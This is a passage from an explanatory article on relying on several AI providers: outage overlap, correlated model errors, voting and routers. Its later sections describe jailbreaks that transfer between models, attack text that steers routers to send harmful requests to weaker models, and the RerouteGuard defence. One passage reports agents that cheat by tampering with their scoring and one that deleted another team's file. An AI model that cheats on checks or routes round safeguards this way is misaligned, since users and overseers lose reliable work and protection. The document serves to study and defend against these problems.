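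The timing alone is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose two providers, A and B, each have 100 incidents a year, large and small, at random times. The chance that one of B's incidents starts within ten minutes of a given incident at A is about 0.4%, so this should happen about once every two and a half years, and more often among three or four providers. Long outages coincide less often than small incidents. But incidents may cluster at busy times of day, which would make coincidences more likely. OpenAI's incidents on 20 April, 19 July, 23 July and 3 September all began between 7 and 8 a.m. Pacific time.

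ChatGPT might have failed partly because Claude and Grok had already failed. ITPro reports speculation on X that their users moved to OpenAI's services and overloaded them. Some users do switch during outages. Runtime's *Anthropic is still struggling with Claude reliability* quotes a startup employee who complained about Claude outages that "push people back to ChatGPT twice a week". The timing on 3 September also fits, since OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour after the others'. But OpenAI blamed a routing error and didn't mention extra demand. A routing error can overload servers without any extra users, as it did on 14 July.

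As more apps set up fallbacks, an outage at one provider could overload another. Say A and B each carry 80 units of traffic and can handle 100. If A fails and 30% of its traffic moves to B, B receives 80 + 24 = 104 units and starts to fail as well. This can happen even if A and B share no computers or networks. The shop's backup works best when few other apps have chosen the same one, but the shop can't know how many have. It can pay B to reserve capacity, but then it pays for computers it hardly ever uses.

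Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers can't judge how likely such an event is to recur when the cause is unclear. The earlier calculation for the shop used a tenth as the share of downtime common to both providers, but the true share could be a fiftieth or a third. Both providers would be down at once for about 1 hour a year at a fiftieth, and for nearly 15 hours at a third.

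### A second host for the same model

The shop could instead keep Claude and also buy it from a second host, such as Amazon or Google. This protects the assistant when Anthropic's service breaks down. Engineers don't need to tune the assistant for a new model, so switching hosts is much less likely to go wrong.

A second host doesn't help when a fault affects the model everywhere. Suppose A is down 0.5% of the time, 0.4% because of its own computers and networks and 0.1% because of faults that affect every host. With a second, equally reliable host, the model is unavailable for 0.001 + 0.004² ≈ 0.1% of the time, or 8.9 hours a year. In the earlier example, two providers with a tenth of their downtime in common were down together for 4.6 hours a year. But if one changeover between providers in five fails, the app's downtime rises to 12.4 hours, which is more than with a second host. On these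 invented figures, a second provider is the better protection against outages only if the app's changeover has been properly tested.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025, on some hosts more than on others. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own service, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon's service. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most likely next word when the model should have chosen it. An outage monitor would have missed all these faults because the replies still arrived.

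A second host therefore needs some testing, but far less than a second model. It also has to be actually separate, because two services that rent computers in the same data centre can stop at the same time, and so can two accounts with the same cloud company. After 3 September, Anthropic customers couldn't tell from the company's explanation whether their requests had been running in Memphis.

### When a working model is withdrawn

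Engineers can end an outage by fixing the fault, but a withdrawn model comes back only if whoever ordered the withdrawal changes course, which may never happen. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were suspended on 12 June 2026. Both were back by 3 September, when Anthropic listed them among the models returning errors.

An app that depended on Fable 5 needed another model in the meantime, but not necessarily another provider. When a suspension covers only certain models, the provider's other models may be good enough. An older Claude model is more likely than a rival's to work with instructions written for Claude, though it may be less capable. President Trump's order of 27 February 2026 was much broader. It required US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.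 The Defense Department and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. Agencies could not comply by switching to an older Claude model or to a second host for Claude. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in March, but an agency planning its next year's work could hardly count on the outcome of the case.

Providers can also cut off a single customer. In June 2025, with less than five days' notice, Anthropic sharply reduced the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, had to several Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Other hosts gave Windsurf partial protection, because Anthropic had limited only its own sales, but Windsurf couldn't buy enough Claude from them to meet demand. It therefore also promoted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount, which gave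 users an alternative, though not the model many of them wanted.

Most withdrawals are less abrupt. Providers regularly retire old models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for models it has released publicly. That is enough for most teams to test a replacement if they start when the notice arrives. Most companies in the model-replacement survey described earlier needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, which is more time than an app has if it loses its model in five days.

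Even a small chance of sudden withdrawal can add more expected downtime than ordinary outages. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the shop loses its model on every host without warning, and that adapting the assistant to another model takes four weeks. The expected loss is 0.02 × 672 hours = 13.4 hours a year. With a second host, 8.9 hours of outages remain, so the total is about 22 hours. With B connected and tested, the shop can switch the same day, so its total stays near the 12.4 hours calculated above, even with one failed changeover in five. In this example, a second provider leaves less expected downtime than a second host if the yearly chance of sudden withdrawal is more than about 0.5%.

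A backup for a withdrawn model has to be good as well as available. During a two-hour outage, the shop can accept a model that handles only simple questions and passes the rest to staff, but over two months that would overwhelm the staff. B also has to handle all the shop's traffic at its normal price.

Withdrawals can have common causes too. A government could restrict every model above a certain level of ability, or every foreign model, and the rule might cover both A and B. A company that makes coding tools competes with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all sell their own, so one provider's reason for cutting it off could apply to the others. An open-weight model on the company's own computers is safer from that kind of decision, but the company then has to keep those computers running.

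## Do models from different providers make different mistakes?

A fallback keeps the shop's assistant running when provider A is down, but it doesn't correct a wrong answer that A's model gives while A is working, such as the promise of a 90-day return period. The app can use provider B's model to catch that mistake only if it asks both models and compares their answers, and only if B's model doesn't make the same mistake.

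### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose the shop asks three models the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a customer can still return a kettle, and goes with the majority. Each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time:

- exactly two models wrong: 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%
- all three wrong: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

If the three models are always wrong on the same questions, the majority answer is wrong 10% of the time, and the shop pays for three answers to get the accuracy of one. Most real cases fall between this and full independence. If half of each model's mistakes are on questions that all three get wrong, and the other half are independent, the majority answer is wrong about 5.8% of the time.

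If each question goes to only one of the three models, the error rate stays at 10% unless the router can predict which model will be right. An app that uses one provider for billing questions and another for delivery questions has no second model to check either one's answers.

With two models there is no majority, but the app can pass disagreements to a member of staff. The mistakes that still reach customers are the ones both models make. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

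both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, the probability that both are wrong is 1% plus 9% times ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong 5.5% of the time, more than five times the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

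When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which alerts the app. The most dangerous case is when both models give the same wrong answer.

### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers tried this idea before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority result. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the method was proposed in 1978, and its cost mostly limited it to safety-critical systems. People are experimenting with N-version programming again because language models have made programs cheap to write.

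The method relies on separate teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program they trusted.

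Six of the programs never failed, and 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and every shared fault in the researchers' initial analysis appeared in programs from both universities. For example, the program had to check for two ways that three points can lie on a straight line, and more than one student checked for only one of them.

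The count of joint failures slightly overstates the problem for a voting system. Each program had to produce 241 results per test, and Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any result was wrong, so two programs could fail the same test in different ways. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* how independently written programs can still fail together, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose 90% of the shop's questions are easy and each model gets 5% of them wrong, while 10% are hard and each model gets 55% of them wrong. Each model's overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. Even if the two models err independently on any particular question, both are wrong 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 ×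 0.55² = 3.3% of the time, rather than the 1% we would get by multiplying their overall error rates (10% × 10%). This gap grows as difficulty varies more from question to question.

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies when the same questions are hard for every version. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* showed that components deliberately built in different ways can, in theory, fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Say model A gets 1% of questions about returns wrong and 19% of questions about deliveries, and model B does the reverse. If the two kinds of question are equally common, each model is wrong 10% of the time, but both are wrong on only 0.2% of questions. The best second model for the shop is therefore one that does well on the questions the first gets wrong.

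### How often language models share mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected answers from hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If they chose among wrong answers at random |
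|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on HELM. Accuracy had a larger effect, since two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 14 points more often. An app that uses the best model from each of two providers is therefore likely to get a pair whose remaining mistakes are unusually similar.

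Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Their measure subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers.

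This also affects apps that have one model judge another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers, and every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a model from Meta as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Meta's model scored 51%.

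Most of the models in those two studies are now old, but newer ones behave similarly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%, so no router or vote that picks one of the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only about 2%, so an app can't work out how often its whole pool will fail from how often pairs of models fail together. With only 17 problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

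Chen also tested whether a router could exploit the differences that do exist. On a mix of easier tests, Claude Opus 4.8 alone scored 92.3%, and a perfect router over 15 models would have scored 96.7%. The best of four real routers beat the best single model by half a percentage point, which could be chance. Another router, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the best single model. The other two did worse than that model alone.

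Voting has done no better. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a vote among 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

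| Test | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence pairs, first set, nine models | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kohli's title comes from a formula for how many independent votes would carry as much information as k correlated ones: k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation). Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation would never raise that number above about 2.6.

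The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the researchers had marked the answers and knew which model was best, while the shop has to choose before it knows. A vote can beat the average model even when it loses to the best one, so it offers some protection against choosing a bad model. But if the shop has marked enough answers to know which model is best, using that model alone will often work better than letting weaker ones outvote it.

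Choosing the second model from another family helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models in five families, reading each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But both models accepted a false claim almost as often in cross-family pairs (8.9% of the time) as in same-family pairs (9.8%), and with a second way of reading the verdicts, cross-family pairs did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an app's choice of two specific models matters far more than whether they come from different families.

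### When many companies use similar models

In what researchers call algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, so the same people suffer from the mistakes everywhere. A customer can complain to a shop whose assistant wrongly refuses a refund, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by every employer's model has nowhere else to apply.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model chosen at random. Even with 20 employers, around 20% of applicants got no interview. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, it would have been 0.3% (0.75^20). Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the agreement between models was error.

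Sharing a system can sometimes work better than using separate ones, however. In simulations in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), employers hired best when they all used one system that combined several algorithms. Employers that each used a different algorithm did almost as well, and those that all used the same single algorithm did worst. The combined system did well because it pooled several independent estimates of each applicant, which similar language models don't provide.

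### Compared with what?

Kim and colleagues used random choice among the wrong answers as their baseline. But many multiple-choice questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, and two people answering independently might often both choose it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author, Nikhil Garg, with the Kim study, argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement the researcher considers normal.

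Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. They also treated each answer option separately, so a tempting wrong answer counted as hard to reject. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues point out that their method has a weakness. It learns which questions are hard from the same models whose agreement it is supposed to explain. If every model has the same blind spot, the method labels those questions "hard" and no longer counts the shared mistake as suspicious. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation appeared only when they added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

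The results were inconclusive on whether the models on HELM are too alike. On Hugging Face, some excess agreement remained, and the models clustered by developer and model family rather than by the subjects they were good at.

A baseline can also be too low, which makes ordinary agreement look alarming. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro defined each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so any two models' errors on an event include the same outcome, which raises the correlation. If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked every probability at random between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore poor evidence that the three models make similar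 forecasts.

Kohli's study is a better test because it measures difficulty by how much people disagreed about each item rather than by the models' own results. On the main set of sentence pairs, the panel scored 22 percentage points lower than independent voters with the same error rates would have. Difficulty explained between 7% and 14% of that shortfall, depending on how finely Kohli divided the items, and at most about a third on the other sets. The items that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people, so difficulty could still account for some of the rest.

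Models from different providers clearly share many mistakes, but it is less certain how much of this comes from the way companies build them. The shop doesn't need to know the cause to decide whether a vote is worth paying for. If both models are wrong on 3.3% of questions, customers get wrong answers at that rate whether the questions are hard or the models have the same flaw. The cause matters when the shop tries to fix the problem. If the returns policy is ambiguous, the shop should rewrite it, because every model will have trouble with it. If the models learned the same wrong rule in training, a model with different training might help.

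### Why models converge

Spiro suggests that models agree because companies train them on much of the same public internet text, refine them with similar methods based on human feedback, and build them on similar designs. Some companies may also train models on other models' outputs, a practice known as distillation, according to Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). A model trained this way can also pick up the other models' mistakes.

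These explanations are mostly conjecture, because companies publish little about how they train their models. But Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and that a different internal design didn't seem to be enough to make a model's mistakes distinctive.

Models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider several models trained on one dataset that happens to include nobody from some small group. Because the data doesn't show how to treat that group, the models can all be accurate overall and all fail on the same people. Training more models on that dataset can't supply the missing examples. If the group makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people misses it 37% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 misses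 it 5% of the time.

### Choosing models by how they behave

A company's name is a poor guide to how its model was made. On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. A developer who used both as a safeguard would have had almost no protection.

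Tieman and Markou looked for a way to spot such pairs without knowing anything about their training. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to 38 models from 20 providers and ran the replies through a file-compression program. Such programs shorten text by finding patterns, so two replies that compress much better together than apart have patterns in common. They then removed the part of this similarity due to the replies' length and the characters in them.

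Pairs of models that wrote more differently by this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated tests, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and for how similar the replies were in meaning. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22, but it was negative on all ten tests. Differences in meaning between replies didn't predict fewer shared mistakes after controlling for the compression measure.

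They also used the measure to choose panels of five models. By majority vote, the chosen panels gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 correct for other panels of equally accurate models. On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority. The chosen panels therefore gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers, but this approach requires running five models.

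The shop can check how much the models' mistakes overlap on its own customers' questions. If staff mark each model's answers to the same 300 questions, they might find that the best model is right on 91% and that all the models are wrong on the same 5%. No vote or router could then raise accuracy on that set above 95%, and the shop could decide whether a gain of at most four percentage points is worth the cost.

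Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial check that doesn't require anyone to grade the answers. The app asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether a 45-day-old purchase is inside the return period and whether it is outside. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in tests of written answers. The check misses any mistake that both models make consistently.

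### Attacks that work on several models

Benchmarks measure how often models fail on questions that weren't designed to fool them, whereas an attacker needs to find only one of the rare inputs that make a model fail. Some attacks work on models from more than one company. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that text developed to defeat the safety training of open-weight models could also work on commercial chatbots. In a large public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in 2025, attacks that succeeded against one AI agent often succeeded against others.

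Even if few attacks transfer from one model to another, an attacker with many attempts can still fool both. Suppose the shop pays a refund only if models from A and B both approve it, and an attacker has 300 messages that fool A's model. If each message independently has a 1% chance of fooling B's model too, the probability that at least one fools both is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The second model still makes the attack easier to notice. On average, the attacker would fail 99 times before succeeding, and the shop's records would show that the two models disagreed each time. The shop could block the attacker after the first few failures. But an attacker who buys access to the same two models can test messages on them first and send the shop only the one that works.

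## Is an app only as safe as its weakest model?

If the shop pays a refund only when two models approve it, an attacker has to fool both. Most apps send each request to a single model, so an attacker has to fool only the model that receives it. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a system's security ultimately depends on its weakest model, and calls this the "water bucket" effect because a bucket holds water only up to its shortest stave. That is true when an attacker can choose the model. Otherwise, the app may be about as safe as its models are on average. An app that requires several models to agree can be safer than its best model.

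### Three models, four results

Suppose the shop has three models in its pool and has given each of them the same harmful test requests.

| Model | Share of the shop's traffic | Harmful-compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 20% |

A customer who knows nothing about the models and asks for help forging a receipt gets whichever model the router picks. If the router splits harmful requests among the models the same way it splits all requests, the app's harmful-compliance rate is the average of the models' rates, weighted by traffic: 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.2%. Model C handles a tenth of the requests but contributes 2 of those 3.2 percentage points.

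An attacker who can steer requests to C succeeds at C's full rate of 20%, however little ordinary traffic C handles. If the shop moved nine-tenths of C's traffic to A, the average rate would fall to about 1.5%, but this attacker's success rate would stay at 20%.

An attacker who can send each request to all three models succeeds if any of them complies. If C complies with every request that A or B would, the attacker's success rate is 20%, the same as with C alone. If the models comply independently, it is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.80) = 22.4%. It could reach 23%, the sum of the three rates, only if no two models complied with the same request. Access to A and B therefore adds little to what an attacker can already do with C.

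The shop could instead require all three models to approve a request before the app acts on it. Suppose each model approves harmful requests as often as it would carry them out. If their approvals are independent, 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004% of harmful requests get through, or one in 25,000. If B and C approve every harmful request that A approves, 1% get through.

Similar limits apply to any pool:

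| Who chooses, and how answers combine | In the example | For any pool |
|---|---|---|
| The router chooses, regardless of harm | 3.2% | The weighted average of the rates |
| An attacker chooses one model | 20% | The highest rate |
| An attacker tries every model | 20% to 22.4% | At least the highest rate, at most the sum of the rates (or 100%) |
| Every model must approve | 0.004% to 1% | At most the lowest rate, possibly zero |

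The ranges in the example run from the case where the models' failures overlap completely to the case where they are independent. Models share many of their mistakes, so the shop shouldn't count on 0.004%, the figure for independent failures.

An app that requires every model to approve a request also refuses any honest request that even one model wrongly refuses. If the three models wrongly refuse 3%, 2% and 1% of honest requests, the app refuses between 3% and 6% of them. The shop might accept that for large refunds, which staff can review, but not for questions about delivery times.

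### How far apart are current models?

The twentyfold gap between A and C is realistic. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes results from the company's public competitions in breaking models' safeguards. In November 2026, the share of successful attempts ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

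Open-weight models also differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests. In December 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a test of 15 of them working as agents, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). From 180,000 real conversations, Arena picked 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It ran each request five times on each model, in an environment cut off from the internet. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, but the rate was 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. On average, models complied at least once in five runs with 28.8% of the requests, so an attacker who can repeat a request may succeed more often than a model's per-run rate suggests.

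Two other comparisons from late 2026 show large gaps between models, but neither measures harmful compliance. One, by Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the system that scores their work. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The figures below come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

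| Model | Provider | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The tasks in this test are ordinary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The agent did a legitimate job in a harmful way, without being asked to do harm. A model that never cheats could still help every customer who wants to forge a receipt.

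Cheating and misuse could be related, though. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that small cheats are a warning about how a model will behave when more is at stake. InternetUA mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Gray Swan tests how often models give in to people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but gave in only about four times as often in the chemical tests (5.7% against 1.4%) and twice as often in the biological ones (6.2% against 2.9%). Judging these two models by their cheating rates would therefore have exaggerated the difference in misuse.

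The other comparison is about guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses AA-Omniscience, a test listed in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, to measure how often models answer wrongly when they could have admitted that they didn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A model that invents a 90-day return period gives a wrong answer to a harmless question, so this kind of guessing isn't harmful compliance either.

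GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's test but guessed most often among these three. A pool may therefore have no single weakest model, because which model is worst depends on the type of failure. The provider is not a reliable guide either. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8% on cheating, so an app that uses only Google could still have a weak model in its pool.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that comes closer to what the shop needs. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. However, the firm tested closed models through their providers' own services, which can include the provider's filters, and tested open-weight models without safety classifiers. An app that adds its own filter to an open-weight model may therefore do better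 than the index suggests. The index also doesn't cover privacy, bias or manipulation.

### Why harmful requests can look easy

The 3.2% average applies if harmful requests are spread across the models in the same proportions as other requests. A router that saves money by sending easy requests to a cheap model may not spread harmful requests that way.

Such a router typically scores each request and sends it to the expensive model if the score is above a threshold. The RouteLLM routers, for example, estimate the probability that people would prefer the expensive model's answer. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can use sample traffic to set the threshold for the balance they want between cost and quality.

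That score has no separate term for harm. A request for a fake receipt is short and needs no calculation, so a router may treat it as easy. The training data could also lead the router to send harmful requests to the cheap model. If people often preferred answers to refusals, the router would learn that the more compliant model does better on such requests.

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested three RouteLLM routers in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* The routers often chose a model by the type of question rather than its difficulty, and sent even very simple arithmetic to GPT-4o, the expensive model. The researchers also tested the routers on 50 harmful requests, both in plain form and rewritten with two methods meant to defeat safety training.

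| Router | Simple arithmetic sent to GPT-4o | Harmful requests sent to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (matches requests to models) | 100% | 4% |
| BERT (a small text classifier) | 98% | 8% |
| Llama-based (a language model that scores requests) | 100% | 48% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |

For the harmful requests, the cheap model was Mistral-7B, which complied with all of them. GPT-4o complied with none of the plain requests or those rewritten by one method, but with 60% of those rewritten to be persuasive. If the matrix-factorisation router sends 96% of plain harmful requests to Mistral without any steering by an attacker, the app carries out 96% of them. It would carry out about 50% if it chose between the two models at random.

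Amazon's commercial router for two of Meta's Llama models sent 69.3% of the harmful requests to the larger model, while its router for Anthropic's models sent only 10% to the stronger one. The 10% figure is a problem only if the smaller Anthropic model is less safe.

Suppose the shop's router sends 60% of harmful requests to C, although C handles only 10% of all traffic. If A and B share the rest in their usual proportions, the app's harmful-compliance rate rises from 3.2% to about 12.5%. To find the real figure, the shop has to run harmful test requests through the router as well as through each model.

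Mistral-7B is an old model with unusually weak safeguards. Cheap models aren't always the least safe. Inkling 2 Small was the safest of the 15 models in Arena's test, and a router that favours a model like it for requests that look easy could make an app safer.

### Attacks on the router

An attacker can also try to change the router's decision. Shafran and colleagues call a system's ability to resist this "control plane integrity", where the control plane is the part that decides which models to use. They found short pieces of text that could be added to almost any request to make a router send it to the expensive model. The attack worked on open-source and commercial routers, even when they had developed the text on a different router, and it didn't make the answers worse. Telling the router to treat a request as difficult didn't work well.

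Shafran and colleagues' main attack costs the app money. A competitor could use it to run up the app's bill, or a customer could use it to get an expensive model's answers at a cheap model's price. If the expensive model is also the safest, the attack lowers the app's harmful-compliance rate. They left for future work the use of such attacks to get around safety measures.

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks that push requests towards either the strong or the weak model. They used four RouteLLM routers, each set to send half of the requests to GPT-4o, the strong model, and half to Mixtral-8x7B, the weak one. On 100 school mathematics problems, Shafran and colleagues' attack method raised GPT-4o's share of requests from 50% to between 93% and 99.6%. The proportion of problems solved rose from 33–38% to 55–58%, close to the 58% GPT-4o solved on its own. The app would have paid for almost twice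 as many GPT-4o answers.

They then tried to send 50 harmful requests to Mixtral, each in five versions, one plain and four rewritten with known methods for defeating safety training. When these 250 prompts were sent directly to the models, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of them and Mixtral to 76%. The table gives the share of prompts that got a harmful answer through each router.

| Router | No attack | Attacker can see the router's scores | Attacker can't see the scores |
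|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Similarity to past requests | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| BERT | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Llama-based | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

Without an attack, all four systems were close to 43.2%, the average of the two models. Under attack, the matrix-factorisation router sent 96.2% of the prompts to Mixtral, which brought the system almost to Mixtral's own rate. The weakest-model argument was nearly right for that router. The other three systems stayed well below 76%, and one attack on the Llama-based router slightly reduced the number of prompts it sent to Mixtral.

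Steering requests to the weak model was harder than steering them to the strong one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added text makes a request look more complex, which tends to push it towards the strong model. The results in the last column may overstate how well an attacker who knows nothing about the router would do, because the researchers prepared that attack using the same four routers.

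An app that uses only one provider can also be exposed to this attack, because the provider's own router can have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the security firm Adversa AI on GPT-5, which OpenAI offered with a router that chose between models. According to the report, adding a short phrase to a harmful request was enough to send the request to a faster, less secure model.

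### Detecting steered requests

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence, RerouteGuard, that checks each request before it reaches the router. They trained a small model on pairs of requests to tell whether both were ordinary, both manipulated, or one of each. RerouteGuard pairs each new request with four ordinary ones and decides by vote whether the new one is ordinary too. Each check takes about nine milliseconds.

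The defence detected nearly all manipulated requests in their tests and wrongly flagged about 4% of ordinary but difficult questions. Other defences did much worse:

- A filter for unnatural-looking text missed attacks written in normal sentences.
- LlamaGuard, which looks for unsafe content, did no better than chance at recognising manipulated requests.
- PromptGuard, which looks for attempts to manipulate a model, caught most attacks but also flagged nearly all ordinary requests.
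- A vote among all four routers made almost no difference, because the same added text fooled them all.

Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted to RerouteGuard. When an attacker could see only the scores that the router and RerouteGuard gave, none of the attacks succeeded. When an attacker fully knew how both worked inside, 26% to 32% of attacks succeeded, compared with 86% to 99% without RerouteGuard. A developer who uses RerouteGuard therefore has good reason to keep the trained detector private.

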